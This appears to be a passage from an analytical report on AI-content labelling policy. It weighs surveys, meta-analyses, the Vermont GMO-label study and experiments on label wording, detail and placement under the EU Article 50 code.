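The model contains no data, and two of its assumptions are generous. It gives unlabelled work full credit, but real viewers are often already suspicious. In the British newsletter experiment, nearly half of those who saw a real photograph with no credit called it AI-generated. If viewers also discount unlabelled work, hiding AI use gains creators less than the table shows. The model also assumes that a human creator wrongly flagged as using AI can clear her name on appeal without loss. Its detector is equally accurate on AI and human work, so one that catches 60% of AI work would initially flag 40% of human creators.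 A platform that used such a detector to deter hiding would seriously harm creators who had not used AI.

### What patchy labelling does

Suppose two creators make equally good AI videos that would each earn $1,000 if viewers didn't discount AI content by 30%. If the platform catches one in three creators who hide their AI use, the creator who discloses earns $700, while the one who hides it averages $853. The honest creator earns about 18% less, so a rule meant to protect viewers mostly helps her competitor. Honest creators may then stop disclosing, which would make labels even rarer.

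Audiences are worse off too, because a missing label can make a fake look more genuine. Going by the German Instagram experiment, this implied authenticity effect cancels out the benefit of labels if platforms label only about one fake in six. Science Feedback found almost exactly that rate for AI-made misinformation, 16.5%. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 33% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects were labeled. At that rate, labels would do some good on balance, assuming that the German results carry over to other platforms.

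That calculation treats the unlabelled fakes as no worse than the labelled ones. They are probably worse, since people who set out to deceive have the most reason to remove marks and hide their use of AI.

### Marks and automatic labels

Machine-readable marks reduce the incentive to hide AI use because they don't depend on the creator's honesty. If the generator marks every file and the platform labels every marked file, an ordinary user doesn't have to decide whether to disclose. In the example, raising detection from one in three to nine in ten makes disclosure the better choice for all three creators. With automatic labels, a platform also doesn't have to guess whether unmarked human work was made with AI.

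Platforms could label many more AI-generated files using the marks that already exist. Of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues generated, 15 contained signals that free tools could detect, yet the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube all labelled the files from Google's Gemini, but only Instagram and X labelled those from OpenAI.

Incompatible standards explain part of this. The IPTC maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata. Its *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that, in March 2026, Meta's AI tool wrote its signal in IPTC metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't read. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA metadata, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. The IPTC recommends that AI companies use both kinds of metadata so that more platforms can pick up the signal.

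Platforms also remove the marks that identify AI content. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files from their companies' systems. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and reposts it may therefore pass on an unmarked copy without meaning to hide anything.

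Viewers can't easily check for themselves either. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. Article 50 requires providers to make their output detectable, but people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, or pay 9.9 yuan to have the marks removed. Automatic labels will mostly catch people who are careless, indifferent or tempted by a few extra views. That would still help honest creators, who compete mainly with these people rather than with fraudsters.

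## Whether the penalty fades: surveys, trends and the case of genetically modified food

If audiences minded AI use less over time, creators would have less reason to hide it, and the worry that mandatory labels entrench stigma would ease. Most label experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether the penalty is growing or shrinking. Evidence on the trend comes from repeated surveys, experiments run at different times, and Vermont's earlier mandatory label on genetically modified food.

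### How many people want labels

Most people say they want to know when AI is involved. Sherlock Communications reports that in the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, 79% of people across 30 countries agreed that companies using AI should have to disclose it, and 40% agreed strongly. That question is much broader than Article 50, and would cover an insurer that sorts its mail with AI. A Pew Research Center survey the same year found that 76% of American adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-generated content from human-made content, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. People with these views could still prefer a good detector to a label on every picture.

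South Korea's labelling law has been in force since January 2026. The polling firm Opensurvey surveyed 900 people there who had used YouTube, Instagram or TikTok in the past month. Lee (2026) reported in *8 in 10 Korean social media users want AI content labels* that 85.6% wanted AI content on social media labelled. According to Jin (2026), in *AI면 AI라고 밝혀라* ("If it's AI, say it's AI"), 54.1% called a label essential, and support for labelling varied little by platform, from 83.3% among TikTok users to 88.0% among YouTube users. After eight months, the law evidently hadn't turned people against labels, though a single poll can't show whether support had risen or fallen.

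None of these questions mentions a cost, which makes it easy to say yes. The history of food labelling suggests treating the answers with some caution. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, note that most American consumers consistently told pollsters they wanted such food labelled, but voters did not back labelling in ballot initiatives.

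### Wanting labels and marking down what carries them

People can ask for labels and then think less of whatever has one without contradicting themselves, unless they want the label as a sign of quality. Someone who finds AI pictures clumsy and doubts what they show has a good reason to want them labelled, because then she can scroll past them.

The Korean answers fit this reading. Jin reports that 49.9% of respondents found AI content artificial or awkward and 39.0% doubted whether its information was true, while only 11.4% called it creative. *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026) also describes Harris Poll research in which 78% of consumers thought AI made advertising seem less authentic, and 73% would put less trust in an advertisement if they suspected AI had made it. If the same distrust produces both the demand for labels and the disclosure penalty, 85% support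 for labels is more a sign that the penalty will occur than evidence against it.

People may also want labels for other people's benefit. Sherlock Communications cites research by Saifuddin Ahmed on the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced than oneself. Ahmed found that people expected deepfakes to sway others more than themselves and overrated their own ability to spot them. In a 2026 study in Ecuador, 65% of respondents said they had recognised AI-made political content and 74% said it hadn't influenced their vote, but they still broadly supported labelling. People who think of labels as protection for others who are more gullible have no reason to consider how they will react to labels themselves.

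People care about honesty separately from quality. Among the Korean respondents, 33.8% said they felt deceived when someone hid AI use. A label can protect a company from accusations of deception without improving anyone's opinion of the work. Valentino clearly disclosed that its late-2025 handbag campaign was AI-generated, but followers still disliked it because they associated the fashion house with human craft.

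### More use, no more comfort

If people penalise AI work mainly because it is unfamiliar, the penalty should shrink as they use AI themselves. The best test of this in news is a survey on generative AI that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford has run every year since 2024, with about 2,000 people in each country. *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and *Generative AI and News Report 2026* adds Australia, Finland and Norway.

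| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used a generative AI system in the past week (original six countries) | 34% | 51% |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |
| Comfortable with news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 19% |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist | 62% | 67% |

"Comfortable" combines the answers "very" and "somewhat". Weekly use nearly tripled in two years, from 18% in 2024, while comfort with AI-made news barely changed. It fell from 21% to 19%, but the researchers don't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the report, describes attitudes to AI in journalism as largely unchanged since 2024.

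Only comfort with human journalism, which was 58% in 2024, changed. Part of the latest rise could come from the new countries, since the gap in comfort between human and AI news was already especially wide in neighbouring Denmark. If the rise is real, the advantage of stories credited to humans over those credited to AI in label experiments could grow even if nobody had come to think worse of AI.

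People's views also depend on what the AI does. In 2025, 55% were comfortable with journalists using AI to correct spelling and grammar and 53% with using it for translation, but only 26% were comfortable with using it to create a realistic image where no photograph existed, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. These figures were very close to those for 2024. Only the share comfortable with AI-written headlines had risen, from 38% to 41%.

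One reason familiarity hasn't helped more may be that many people doubt anyone checks AI output. Only 33% thought journalists always or often checked it before publishing, with 57% saying so among people who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. According to fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 survey traces pessimism about AI in news media, government and politics to a belief that these institutions are dishonest. The survey also found that, after controlling for how many AI tools people had heard of, those who knew more about AI trusted it slightly less because they knew more about its limits. Distrust of that kind isn't stigma, and there is no reason to expect it to fade with experience unless AI systems or newsrooms improve.

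Yet people who choose AI as a source mostly trust it. Simon (2026), one of the researchers behind the survey, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who used it for advice. These users are self-selected. Those who used AI for news were 9% of respondents, and most people who distrust chatbots presumably don't ask them about the news. Chatbot users also know what they are getting and can ask follow-up questions, whereas a reader who finds an AI label on a newspaper article may feel that the paper has given her less than it promised. Convenience attracts many more people to AI than reliability does, with 64% giving faster and easier answers as a main reason for using it and 21% saying it was more reliable than other sources.

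Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, adds that discomfort was particularly high for commentary and opinion, where readers want a person's view. Better models may not reduce this discomfort. General opinion of AI can also worsen as use grows. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Americans who expected generative AI to make society better fell by 6 percentage points, and the share who expected it to make society worse rose by 7.

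### Twenty years of experiments

The trend in experiments is more hopeful. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis that averages 440 effect sizes from 172 studies published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants in total. Each effect size compares how people responded to an AI and to a human doing the same job, such as recommending an investment or diagnosing an illness. On average, people responded worse to the AI (d = −0.21).

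The effects behind that average vary widely. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.29 to −0.14, reflects only uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in one more study would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so the next study could find a strong aversion to AI or a strong preference for it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people respond better to the AI in about a third of settings. The average of −0.21 is therefore a poor estimate of the penalty a particular label would bring.

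The table shows how the average changed between the two most recent periods, overall and by the kind of response.

| Response | 2015–2019 | From 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Judgments, such as how competent the AI is | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.32 | −0.19 |

With a d of −0.42, a random person's response to the human is more favourable than a random person's response to the AI about 62% of the time. At −0.12, that falls to 53%. The aversion has disappeared from judgments of competence. It is smaller than before in feelings and behaviour but still statistically significant, so people seem to have accepted that AI can do the work sooner than they have come to like it. This matters for labels on stories, emotional support and influencers' posts, where feelings are especially important.

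#### What the trend leaves open

Each study in the meta-analysis recruited its own participants, so the decline might mean that public opinion changed or that researchers started to study different things. The aversion was −0.83 for robots and −0.24 for algorithms, and −0.80 in transport and −0.12 in business operations. If research moved from self-driving cars towards office software, the average aversion would fall even if nobody's opinion had changed.

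The studies also stop in 2023, so they include few, if any, of the experiments in which someone admits to using ChatGPT. Later results don't clearly continue the decline. The warehouse director in Schilke and Reimann's experiment lost much more trust than a d of −0.12 would suggest, while Claude's byline had no reliable effect on responses to a short story. Those experiments differ too much from the older ones, and from each other, to show a trend in either direction.

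The studies also don't test legal labels. They compare AI with a human, so their results include any extra credit people give to humans. The average was −0.27 when the human was an expert, but 0.01, or no aversion, when the human was not. Readers of an ordinary web page aren't told whom to compare the AI with, so they have to imagine someone. A label may therefore hurt a medical journal more than an anonymous account, although the studies didn't test that directly.

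Participants who judged both the AI and the human showed an average aversion of −0.38, compared with −0.19 for those who judged only one. Most people will see labels in feeds that mix labelled and unlabelled posts, and this result is consistent with the suspicion that experiments with a single labelled item understate the penalty there.

*Not all AI is created equal* also says in its abstract that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, which would suggest that laboratory work exaggerates the problem. Its separate comparisons support that claim only weakly. Studies of actual behaviour averaged −0.14, against −0.23 for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. Field studies averaged −0.25, slightly more negative than the −0.21 elsewhere, but they provided only 21 of the 440 effects.

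A separate meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, is more relevant to labels because it covers how viewers respond when they know that AI helped make a picture. The penalty was small for how people perceived a work, how it moved them and how much they valued it, but moderate for the knowledge and meaning they brought to it. For example, a viewer who learns that no painter chose to put an empty chair in the corner may like the picture almost as much but stop asking why the chair is there. Growing confidence in AI's skill might not lead viewers to start asking again.

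### Getting used to labels, or no longer seeing them

The penalty could fade for two reasons, and researchers can't distinguish them from ratings alone because ratings would recover either way. People might come to accept AI work, in which case labels would still inform them and would harm honest publishers less. Or, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict, people might stop noticing labels out of fatigue, and a labelled deepfake would then fool them as easily as an unlabelled one.

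To separate the two, researchers would have to show some people a feed with labels and others the same feed without them for weeks or months, and regularly check both what they had noticed and what they thought. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind. People can also overlook a label without being fatigued. In the British newsletter experiment, nearly half of the readers who saw "AI-generated" under a picture said that it wasn't.

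Few people have seen enough AI labels on news to tire of them. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 77% of respondents used news every day, but only 19% saw AI labels daily and another 9% weekly. In 2026, Simon reports, 24% had seen one in the past week. The 2026 interviews ran from 14 August to 28 September, starting less than two weeks after Article 50 took effect, so they provide very little evidence about its effects. Fatigue is more likely to appear in China, where the rules cover far more content and took effect eleven months before Article 50.

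Comparing countries is a crude way to check whether frequent labels breed hostility. In 2025 about a third of people in Japan and Argentina said they saw AI labels on news every day, compared with 16% in France and the US, 12% in Denmark and 6% in the UK. The preference for human-made over AI-made news was smallest in Japan and Argentina, whereas one would expect it to be larger there if labels entrenched stigma. But people in both countries were also more positive about AI in general, which may be why publishers there label so freely, and people don't reliably remember whether they saw small captions.

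Labels aren't consistently associated with less suspicion either. In Argentina, 30% of people often or always suspected that unlabelled news was AI-made, the highest share among the six countries, compared with about 10% in Japan.

### Vermont's labels on genetically modified food

Vermont has surveys from before and after a compulsory label appeared on a controversial technology, which AI research still lacks. The state passed its law in 2014, and from 1 July 2016 food containing genetically modified ingredients had to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" or a "partially produced" version. It was the only state labelling law of its kind to take effect. President Obama signed a federal law overriding it before the end of July, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

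Scientists widely regard genetically modified food as safe, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed mandatory labels for it. The worry, much like the one about AI labels, was that shoppers would read a neutral statement about production as a warning. Others thought a label would make people less anxious by giving them a sense of control.

Kolodinsky and Lusk tested these predictions with difference-in-differences, the method Wang and Liang used for Kickstarter. They compared 2,755 answers from telephone surveys in Vermont with 5,116 from online surveys in the rest of the country, taken in the same months. Vermonters rated how strongly they supported or opposed genetically modified organisms in the food supply, while other Americans rated how concerned they were that such food was a health hazard. Both groups used a five-point scale on which higher numbers meant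 more opposition or concern.

| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016, with labels | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017, with labels | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Across all the answers, the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country averaged about 0.62 points before the labels and 0.34 afterwards. This drop of 0.28 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, is the simplest estimate of the labels' effect. The estimate barely changed when Kolodinsky and Lusk adjusted for age, education, income and politics, but it grew to 0.59 when they also allowed Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends.

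The 19% fall in opposition for which the study is known comes from dividing this larger figure, 0.59, by the level of opposition after labelling, 3.08. Dividing it by 3.67, the level there would have been without labels, gives a fall of 16%. The simple estimate gives about 7%. None of these percentages is the share of Vermonters who changed their minds.

#### How much the result can bear

The strongest reason to doubt the estimated effect is in the table. Opposition in Vermont jumped in March 2016, a few months before the labels arrived, and dropped sharply by November. By March 2017, both opposition and the gap with the rest of the country were back near their 2014 and 2015 levels, so comparing that survey with the first two would suggest that the labels had done nothing. The effect comes from one unusually high survey before the law took effect and one unusually low one after it. The early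 rise probably also explains why the estimate doubled with separate trends, because the effect is then measured against a continued rise in opposition.

The two groups answered different questions. Kolodinsky and Lusk reply that any constant difference between the questions cancels out because they compare changes. That works only if answers to both questions would have changed in parallel without the law, and political argument may well affect opposition to a technology without affecting worry about one's own food in the same way. The study also has only five surveys from one state with a labelling law, and adding respondents wouldn't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that happened in Vermont in 2016.

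It also isn't clear that Vermonters noticed the labels. Kolodinsky and Lusk found no significant change in the share who had sought or seen information about genetic engineering. They mention this as a sign that publicity campaigns didn't drive the result, but it also casts a little doubt on the idea that reading labels reassured people.

Seeing labels in ordinary shops for months does not appear to have turned shoppers against genetically modified food, though the evidence that the labels reduced opposition is weaker. If the labels had worked as warnings, opposition should have risen relative to the rest of the country, but the gap was no wider in either of the later surveys than its average before the law.

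#### From food to AI

Kolodinsky and Lusk measured attitudes to genetic engineering, whereas most AI studies measure ratings of the labelled item. These can move in opposite directions, since a shopper might pass over a labelled cereal and still become less hostile to the technology after seeing how many ordinary products use it. The Vermont result is therefore compatible with a disclosure penalty on every item, and it is more direct evidence about stigma than most of the AI experiments.

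Lusk gave a possible explanation in Wallheimer's article for Purdue University. A shopper who sees the label on a brand she trusts may decide that the ingredients are fine if the company is comfortable using them. A newspaper with loyal readers might benefit in the same way, and Sherlock Communications mentions research in which a brand's existing followers reacted less badly to AI disclosure than other people did. An anonymous account that posts a deepfake has no such reputation to reassure viewers.

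The food was also safe, so becoming less worried about it brought people closer to the scientific view. Some AI content is accurate and some is fraudulent, so a public that grew relaxed about all of it would be easier to deceive. Vermont's labels went on packaged products from every manufacturer the law covered, while platforms still miss most deepfakes on sensitive subjects. Shoppers had probably eaten many of the labelled foods for years without harm, but someone who learns that a video was synthetic gets no comparable reassurance.

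A similar comparison is possible for AI, with better data than there was for Vermont. Since 2024, the Reuters Institute has asked the same questions in Denmark and France, where Article 50 now applies, and in Argentina, Japan, the UK and the US, where it doesn't. If comfort with AI-made news fell in Denmark and France over the next few years and held steady in the other four countries, that would be a real sign of entrenched stigma. Two countries is still a small sample, though. British and American readers also see labels from global platforms, so even a large effect of the law could look small.

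## Which label designs do better

Public attitudes to AI may take years to change, but a publisher can quickly change a label's wording, how much it explains, whether it uses text or an icon, where it goes and how often it appears. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly in small experiments. They usually judge a design by how much trust it preserves, which is a poor measure on its own because a label can preserve trust by going unnoticed.

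### What the words tell people

People who read "AI-generated" tend to assume that a machine did everything. Altay and Gilardi found no significant penalty on headlines when they told readers that AI had only polished a journalist's article. A newspaper that puts "AI-generated" on a story its reporter wrote and a chatbot tidied therefore misinforms its readers and probably loses some of their trust. The researchers Miotto and Helberger raised this problem in comments on the first draft of the EU's code.

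Labels that describe a smaller role for AI sometimes carry a smaller penalty. In the Instagram experiments by Seeger and colleagues, "AI-enhanced" reduced engagement about half as much as "AI-generated" did. But people rated medical advice from a human working with AI no better than advice from AI alone, and readers still penalized stories when told that the writer had used AI as a tool. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a spelling check to a text whose only human contribution was the prompt, so a cautious reader has some reason to suspect that AI did most of the writing.

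Disclosures that suggest effort by the creator help in some settings. The penalty on TikTok posts disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded difficult to use, and people were more willing to back Kickstarter projects whose creators explained in detail what AI had done. It's less clear whether mentioning human review helps. Miotto and Helberger cite research in which readers wanted to know about human oversight, among other things, but having that information may not make them trust the article more.

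The EU requires a label on text only when no competent person has checked it, so the most informative wording would be something like "AI-generated, not checked by an editor". There seem to be no published tests of such a label, and few publishers would use it voluntarily.

### How much to explain

The most direct test of how much detail a news label should give is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, in which Prajod, Cools and colleagues recruited 40 people on the campus of a research institute. Participants read articles of 250 to 300 words, half about politics and half about lifestyle, that ChatGPT had rewritten from stories by outlets such as the BBC and CNN. In the first of three sessions, everyone read four articles without any disclosure. The researchers then randomly split the participants into two groups for the other two sessions. One group saw a single line above each article, such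 as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other saw a paragraph listing what AI had done, with a note that a human had reviewed the article and an email address for reporting errors. AI had made only small changes to the articles in one of these two sessions and had written most of the text in the other.

Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, which gave a trust score from 3 to 15. They could spend a token to see which news organisation the original story came from. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

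| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Articles whose source they checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure did almost no harm. The detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles and reduced subscriptions, even though it was the only one to mention human review. Mentioning human review may still help, because the same paragraph also listed tasks AI had handled, such as "factual synthesis", which could explain the drop. A cleaner test would add only the sentence about review.

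The experiment is also small, with a final sample of 34. The researchers excluded six people who said in interviews that they hadn't noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, despite being told to read it. The percentages imply 16 people in the one-line group and 18 in the detailed group, so two people changing their minds would move a subscription rate in the detailed group by 11 points. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance, but the fall was significant for articles that AI had mostly written, where four of the 18 wanted to subscribe.

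The session without disclosure always came first, so boredom or practice could explain part of the difference between it and the later sessions. This is a particular problem for source-checking, because the researchers falsely told participants that tokens were limited, and people may have saved them for later. Eight said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. The comparison between the one-line and detailed groups is more reliable, because both saw their labels in the same sessions.

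Prajod and colleagues had planned to treat source-checking as a sign of distrust, but in the interviews 22 people said they checked a source out of interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust. If the increase in source-checking is real, it is a point in favor of labels whatever the motive, since readers looked further instead of just rating the article lower. Most of the increase came with a one-line label.

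Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed version, 11 preferred the single line, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. Most therefore preferred the version that led readers to trust lifestyle articles less. That preference may be reasonable. If readers trusted the articles with one-line labels partly because they didn't know what the AI had done, the detailed version may have left them better informed. But six people predicted that readers would skip the detailed version, and some compared this to accepting cookies without reading the notice.

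The effect of detail also depends on the kind of content being labelled. In an experiment reported in *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, looked at six replies from AI bots and six news posts with AI images, all on social media. One group saw no labels, one saw short labels and one saw longer ones. For the bots, the short label read "AI social bots", and the longer one added a box saying that a large language model produced the replies.

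The short label raised students' trust in the bots but lowered their trust in the news posts and their willingness to share them. The longer labels reduced engagement overall and sharply reduced news sharing. Half of the news was false, so some of the drop in sharing may have been desirable. The longer image labels gave advice as well as technical information, so length alone may not explain their effect. Light internet users benefited most from short labels, while heavy users responded better to explanations. With about 20 students in each group, such comparisons are only suggestive.

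Detail seems to have helped on Kickstarter because it showed backers what the creator had contributed, whereas much of the detail in the news experiment listed jobs that a journalist would normally do. This explanation is speculative, but it would be easy to test by keeping the label's length constant and varying whose work it describes.

### Icons, text and the Commission's tests

Under the EU's code, the main element of a visible label must be the letters "AI" in capitals. Signatories can use their own design if it follows this rule, or one of three free icons from the European Commission. One icon reads "AI generated", one reads "AI modified", and the basic one reads only "AI". The drafters encourage signatories to add "generated" or "modified" but don't require it.

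Miotto and Helberger had asked the drafters to test icons with users before release, and the Commission did so in several EU countries. According to the code's annex, people noticed all the designs, but those with a clear text label, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said explicit words made it clearer what kind of content they were seeing. This is plausible, because viewers can learn from two letters that AI was involved, but not how.

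When the Commission published the code in June 2026, it promised to release the findings and methodology later. The annex omits the number of participants, their countries, the content they saw and the size of the differences. It lists trust and perceived authenticity among the things tested but gives no result for either. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports from the Commission's web guidance that the basic icon did better on all measures with a text label. If those measures include trust, it isn't clear whether people had more trust in the label or in the content. The tests are reasonable evidence that words help people understand the icon, but they can't show whether the icon causes a disclosure penalty or helps anyone spot a deepfake.

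Other symbols are probably worse. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, points out that many apps use a sparkle to advertise an AI feature, so it doesn't clearly show that AI made a particular picture or paragraph. He recommends pairing any icon with plain text. Even the letters "AI" aren't universal. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, offers a set in Slovenian, and the code allows a national-language acronym where a country's language laws rule out English.

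### Placement and repetition

Readers often miss labels in plain sight, as they did in the short-story and newsletter experiments, so the EU code focuses on visibility. A label has to be clear at first exposure, without a click or sustained attention, and placed where nothing else on the screen covers it, such as the top right corner of an image. On text it might go near the headline. A video needs one at the start, where possible at regular intervals, and at least after each advertising break. Repeating the label is meant to reach people who join a livestream halfway or see only a clip or screenshot. Audio deepfakes need a spoken notice at the beginning, with reminders where appropriate. Labels that people find only after opening a video's description, where YouTube has often put them, wouldn't meet this standard.

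The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) required an icon throughout short deepfake videos. The final rules are looser and only encourage continuous display, where it's possible and appropriate. Viewers could easily miss a label that fades after two seconds in a ten-second clip that plays in a loop.

There is little direct evidence on where labels work best or how often to repeat them. Prajod and colleagues put every disclosure at the top of the article and acknowledge that they didn't study position. Repeating a label helps in video, where each viewer may see a different part, but it also makes people more likely to stop noticing labels altogether. Readers who have seen the notice beside an article's headline gain little from seeing it again. Some of the explanation could go at the end of the article. When Toff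 and Simon listed the AI's sources below the text, most of the drop in trust disappeared.

#### A short label that opens

A label that people can open might keep the notice short for most readers and give detail to those who want it. Fifteen participants in the news experiment suggested something like this unprompted, including eight of the eleven who preferred the single line. Bontcheva and colleagues write that stakeholders and research point to promising effects on trustworthiness. The final code encourages an interactive second layer, and a task force is to develop one for the EU icon.

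The evidence on layered labels so far mostly concerns what people say they would like. Prajod and colleagues leave tests of such labels to future research, and the hover box on the bots in Henan didn't increase the students' trust. Many readers will also never open the second layer. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, wants an interactive icon, but its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* warns that a neutral icon linked to a record of how the content was made leaves users to interpret it for themselves. The first layer should therefore contain whatever people need to avoid being deceived, such as "face replaced with AI", and the second can hold the details for fact-checkers.

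### The distinction that the drafters dropped

The first draft of the EU code, published in December 2025, sorted content into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content had no authentic human-authored input, according to the law firm Ashurst. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work, with examples including object removal and beauty filters, according to the law firm Freshfields. In March 2026 the drafters removed the classification. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes this as part of a simpler and more flexible approach.

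Bontcheva and colleagues don't discuss the classification separately in their introduction to the second draft, but their general reasons fit it. They made measures that went beyond the AI Act voluntary, and left the scope of key definitions to the Commission's Guidelines. The Act requires deployers to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated" and imposes the same duty in both cases, so requiring companies to choose between categories would have gone beyond the Act.

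The experts had also yet to settle whether trivial uses of AI should count, according to Aarhus University, where the labelling group's chair, Anja Bechmann, works. A beauty filter that smooths someone's skin and a tool that removes a protester from a photograph would both have been "AI-assisted", although only the second is likely to deceive anyone about an event.

Miotto and Helberger had welcomed the two categories because they were more informative than a flat "AI-generated" label. WITNESS thought that dropping them created "the worst of both worlds", since companies were still asked in the second draft to specify the kind of AI involvement but no longer had shared rules for deciding it. Two platforms could then label the same picture differently. WITNESS urged the drafters to choose either a neutral icon that leads to the production record or fixed categories with clear definitions.

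The final icons restore part of the distinction. According to PPC Land, "AI generated" is for content that AI made entirely, without human editorial control, and "AI modified" is for existing human-made content that AI has altered. Photographers who complained about Meta's "Made with AI" label would presumably have found the second icon much fairer. But "modified" is narrower than "assisted". For example, neither icon describes an AI-generated scene that an illustrator has painted over. The illustrator could use the basic icon and add her own wording.

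Because the extra word is voluntary, deployers can choose whichever description suits them best when the facts are unclear. An analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, cited by PPC Land, suggests that the word was left optional because of copyright. "Generated" may imply that a work has no human author, and copyright law doesn't protect works without one. If audiences also penalise "modified" less, as the Instagram experiments suggest, deployers have two reasons to prefer it, and viewers usually can't check whether it is accurate.

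### Warnings, quality labels and human-made marks

A label could instead warn people about the risk of being misled. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the labels "manipulated" and "false" lowered belief in misleading posts more than "AI-generated" did. The EU drafters chose not to do this, and state in the code that the disclosure isn't meant to inform people about the trustworthiness of the content. One reason to keep AI disclosure separate from such warnings is that somebody has to decide what is misleading. People who post fakes to deceive won't add the warning, so the task falls to platforms and fact-checkers, who can't review everything and will sometimes be wrong.

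Miotto and Helberger argue that the EU label acts as a warning, and propose a "quality" label that says how AI was used and what safeguards the publisher applied. On a health website, it might read "AI drafted this summary and a pharmacist checked the doses." They cite work by Scharowski and colleagues finding that certification labels could increase people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. They also hope that labeling well-made AI content would stop readers from assuming that everything without a warning is human-made.

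More trust is an improvement only if the safeguards are real, so a quality label needs independent verification. The detailed disclosures in the news experiment were roughly quality labels without that verification, and they didn't raise trust. EU law also gives publishers little reason to adopt a quality label. An AI article that a responsible editor has checked needs no label, so a careful publisher that disclosed its use of AI anyway would risk a loss of trust that less open competitors avoid.

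Another approach is to label human-made work instead. Miotto and Helberger suggest that labelling some content as human-made could keep people from becoming too sceptical of everything online, and one participant in the news experiment also wanted short notices on entirely human articles. This suits photography best, because a camera can sign a file when it takes the picture. Text has no comparable proof of origin, since a writer can retype what a chatbot produced.

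People often rate work more highly when they believe a person made it, so a human-made mark would probably be valuable, and dishonest sellers would have a reason to forge it. Photographers with older cameras might come under suspicion because their pictures lacked it. The mark would also prove only where a picture came from, not that its caption was true.

### Labels written to reassure

In the news experiment, 17 people said they would think better of outlets that disclose AI use because those outlets seem more transparent. Two worried that outlets could exploit this by misrepresenting how much AI they use, and the word "whitewashing" came up. Prajod and colleagues want researchers to look for manipulative disclosure designs.

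In the Kickstarter research, disclosures that sounded sincere made people more willing to pledge, even though ChatGPT had rewritten them for the experiment. The TikTok result is similar, since the tool only had to sound difficult. Designers who pick the wording that loses the least trust will therefore tend to produce labels that flatter the work. Better labels include details that a careless publisher couldn't truthfully copy, such as the name of the editor who checked the figures, rather than a claim like "We use AI responsibly."

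### When AI help is everywhere

Almost all participants in the news experiment believed that journalists already use AI, and they accepted its use for editing. Three asked whether disclosure was necessary at all, especially when AI was only an editing tool. If journalists use AI at some point on nearly every article, a label for any use of AI will appear on nearly every article and won't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

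That is a reason to set a threshold more than a reason to reject labels. Friedman notes that the EU's visible labels don't cover the vast majority of AI-assisted work. The drafters were also aware of the problem, and wrote in the second draft that the refined icon should avoid over-labelling. The hard part is deciding which changes matter, because the same tool can remove a lamp post from a holiday picture or a weapon from a news photograph.

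### Europe's narrow duty and China's broad one

The EU's visible labelling duty fits much of this evidence. It covers realistic synthetic pictures, sound and video, where a label can correct a false belief about whether something happened, and AI text that nobody has properly checked. It does not cover most accurate, reviewed work, so readers have less reason to discount that work and may take longer to tire of the labels they do see.

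The duty to label doesn't cover private individuals who post pictures, so a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. The code also lets signatories show only "AI", although the Commission's own tests favoured the version with an extra word.

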